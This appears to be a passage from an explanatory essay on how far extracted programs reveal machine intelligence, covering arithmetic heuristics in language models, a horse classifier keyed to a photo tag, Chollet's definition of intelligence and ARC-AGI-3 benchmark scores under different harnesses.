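The researchers chose the types themselves, so a different set might have made the same units look more orderly. These models also read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads digits one at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

The two paths that Anthropic's researchers later traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for a sum's rough size and one for its last digit, look like a better organised patchwork. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same units whether a sum appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, copying the shared units' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. This result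 is less impressive than it sounds because these units help to write the answer, so copying their values partly copies the answer. Still, the overlap suggests that the rules are about numbers rather than particular wordings. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the field as still divided between explanations based on heuristics and those based on more orderly digit-by-digit mechanisms.

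Someone who assumed that these models add the way schoolchildren do should think less of their arithmetic, but only when they produce the answer in one step. A model that writes out its working column by column may be following a different procedure. Using a patchwork of methods isn't a reason to dismiss a model's arithmetic either, since people also use one when they recall that seven eights are 56 and check a bill by its rough size.

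### A cue that has nothing to do with horses

An extracted rule may concern something other than what the system was meant to recognise. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier, of an older type than deep neural networks, that was good at recognising horses. They traced its decisions to the pixels that influenced them most. For many pictures, these were in a corner, where the photographs' source had left a text tag. Many of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. The classifier no longer reported a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it reported one in a picture of a sports car after they pasted the tag onto it.

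On test pictures from the same collection, the tag is almost as reliable a cue as the horse itself, so the accuracy score didn't reveal that the classifier relied on the tag. Finding this cue is a good reason to think less of the classifier, because the explanation correctly predicts errors on untagged horses and tagged cars. This is different from being disappointed merely because something has been explained.

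The Breakout network that ignores the bricks is a milder case. Its rule is based on the ball, which is what matters in the ordinary game, but a reader of its program can predict that the network would do badly in a version that rewarded aiming at particular bricks.

### When the more capable networks are the readable ones

In the small transformers studied by Huang and colleagues, readable programs went with broader competence. Most of the networks that still worked on longer inputs yielded short programs, and none of those that failed on longer inputs yielded one that held at every length tested. People who think less of a machine once they can follow its program would therefore tend to make the mistake of marking down the networks that worked on longer inputs.

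A short program has little room for special cases. Three lines totaling about 100 characters hold at most about 800 bits, while storing unrelated answers for 1,000 strings, each answer one of 26 letters, would take about 4,700 bits. If a program that short gives the right answer for all 1,000 strings, it must be using some regularity in the task, and that regularity will usually extend to other strings.

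A short extracted program is a reason to think more of the network only if it also works on cases the training examples don't cover. The rule "It's a horse if there is a tag in the corner" is shorter than any accurate description of a horse, but it fails on pictures of horses without the tag.

This may not extend far beyond small formal tasks. Huang and colleagues chose problems such as sorting and copying, for which a short rule exists. The relation was reversed for handwritten digits, where the networks that Astra wrote to a plan it could state did far worse than a trained network that nobody has turned into a short program. If a task has no short rule, a program that describes a network good at the task will probably be long, and insisting on a readable program means accepting a worse network.

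Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program in their programming language, because its training text is so varied. But they find it plausible that a language model contains simple sub-programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the two-step method their small network used for copying, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs whatever followed it. This method also occurs in large language models, where researchers call it an induction head.

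### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which the assessments above do not measure. By this definition, the less experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at a range of tasks that are new to it, the more intelligent it is. Great skill at one task may only reflect how much practice or programming went into it. On this view, the intelligence behind a finished chess program belongs to the process that produced it.

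The Breakout network fits this description well. It failed when the board was mirrored, and more play would not have helped because nothing in the network changes as it plays. Astra had to write a new network for the mirrored game. Under Chollet's definition, Astra gets the credit and the network gets none, however elegant the network's program is.

Chollet's definition also rates Block's machine as unintelligent, provided one counts everything that went into it. The machine seems to learn within an hour's conversation. If someone teaches it a new card game, it will ask sensible questions and then play, because the programmers wrote out that conversation too. Judged by its behaviour alone, the machine acquires skills as fast as any person. But it needed all those prepared answers to do so, and relative to that much built-in knowledge its efficiency is practically zero. Applying the definition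 therefore also requires some knowledge of what is inside a system, or at least of how it came about.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A language model's weights don't change while it is in use. If a fixed program can't be intelligent, it seems that neither such a model nor an exact copy of it can be.

Yet these models do pick things up within a conversation. Given "tap becomes pat, dog becomes god, bin becomes", a model can continue with "nib", and it could do the same with a rule somebody invented that morning. An induction head shows the simplest form of this. If a story mentions a character called Vorlin Teps, the head can supply "Teps" the next time "Vorlin" appears. The weights contain a procedure for using names that turn up in the text, but the name itself is stored only in the text, so the model doesn't retain it after the conversation ends.

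Whether a program is fixed can't be the right test of intelligence, because no computer could ever pass it. Even the code that trains a network is fixed, and only the data it works on, the weights, changes as it runs. Chollet's distinction still separates a program that only exercises a skill from one that turns new experience into skill. A language model given a long text to work from can do some of both.

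Chollet's benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series, are meant to measure the second ability. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of a visual pattern and has to find the rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes these versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence. Models now largely succeed at both, and the commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports scores above 90% on each for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to find out what its moves do and what the goal is.

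For each level, the score is the number of moves a person needed divided by the number the system needed, squared and capped at 1. A system that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 gets 1%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all 135 games and no leading model reached 1%.

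ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September, at a cost of about $26,000. That score could mean solving every level with about 26% more moves than the human standard, or matching the standard on some levels and failing others. ARC Prize obtained it with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features, ARC Prize recorded 99.9% on the same day.

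Memory matters this much because the weights are fixed, so a model can keep what it learns about a game only in its text. In an earlier case, OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official harness, which threw away the model's reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% that way and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of cutting it off. The weights were the same in both set-ups. The rise is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. With its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six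 levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Some improvements from a harness should not be credited to the model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness people had built by hand for one known game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. As with Jones's chess, the high score reflected somebody else's ability. Chollet made a similar distinction in a response The Decoder also reports, saying that custom-made harnesses are off limits but general settings open to every customer are fair, as long as testers report them and their cost.

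Old skills can also interfere with learning new ones. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 suggested that an unfamiliar game might be Breakout, which has bricks and a paddle, when the game was about combinations of keys. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes this as a common pattern in models that scored below 1% at the time. One would expect this mistake from a system with a store of known games and no good way to learn another. Astra's results suggest that newer systems have largely overcome the problem.

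The scores still measure only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. They count moves within a game, but not the computation behind each move or the text and games a model was trained on. That training includes far more text than a person could read. Nobody has yet extracted the procedure Astra uses to learn a new game, so it is also unknown whether that procedure is one compact method or thousands of partial ones.
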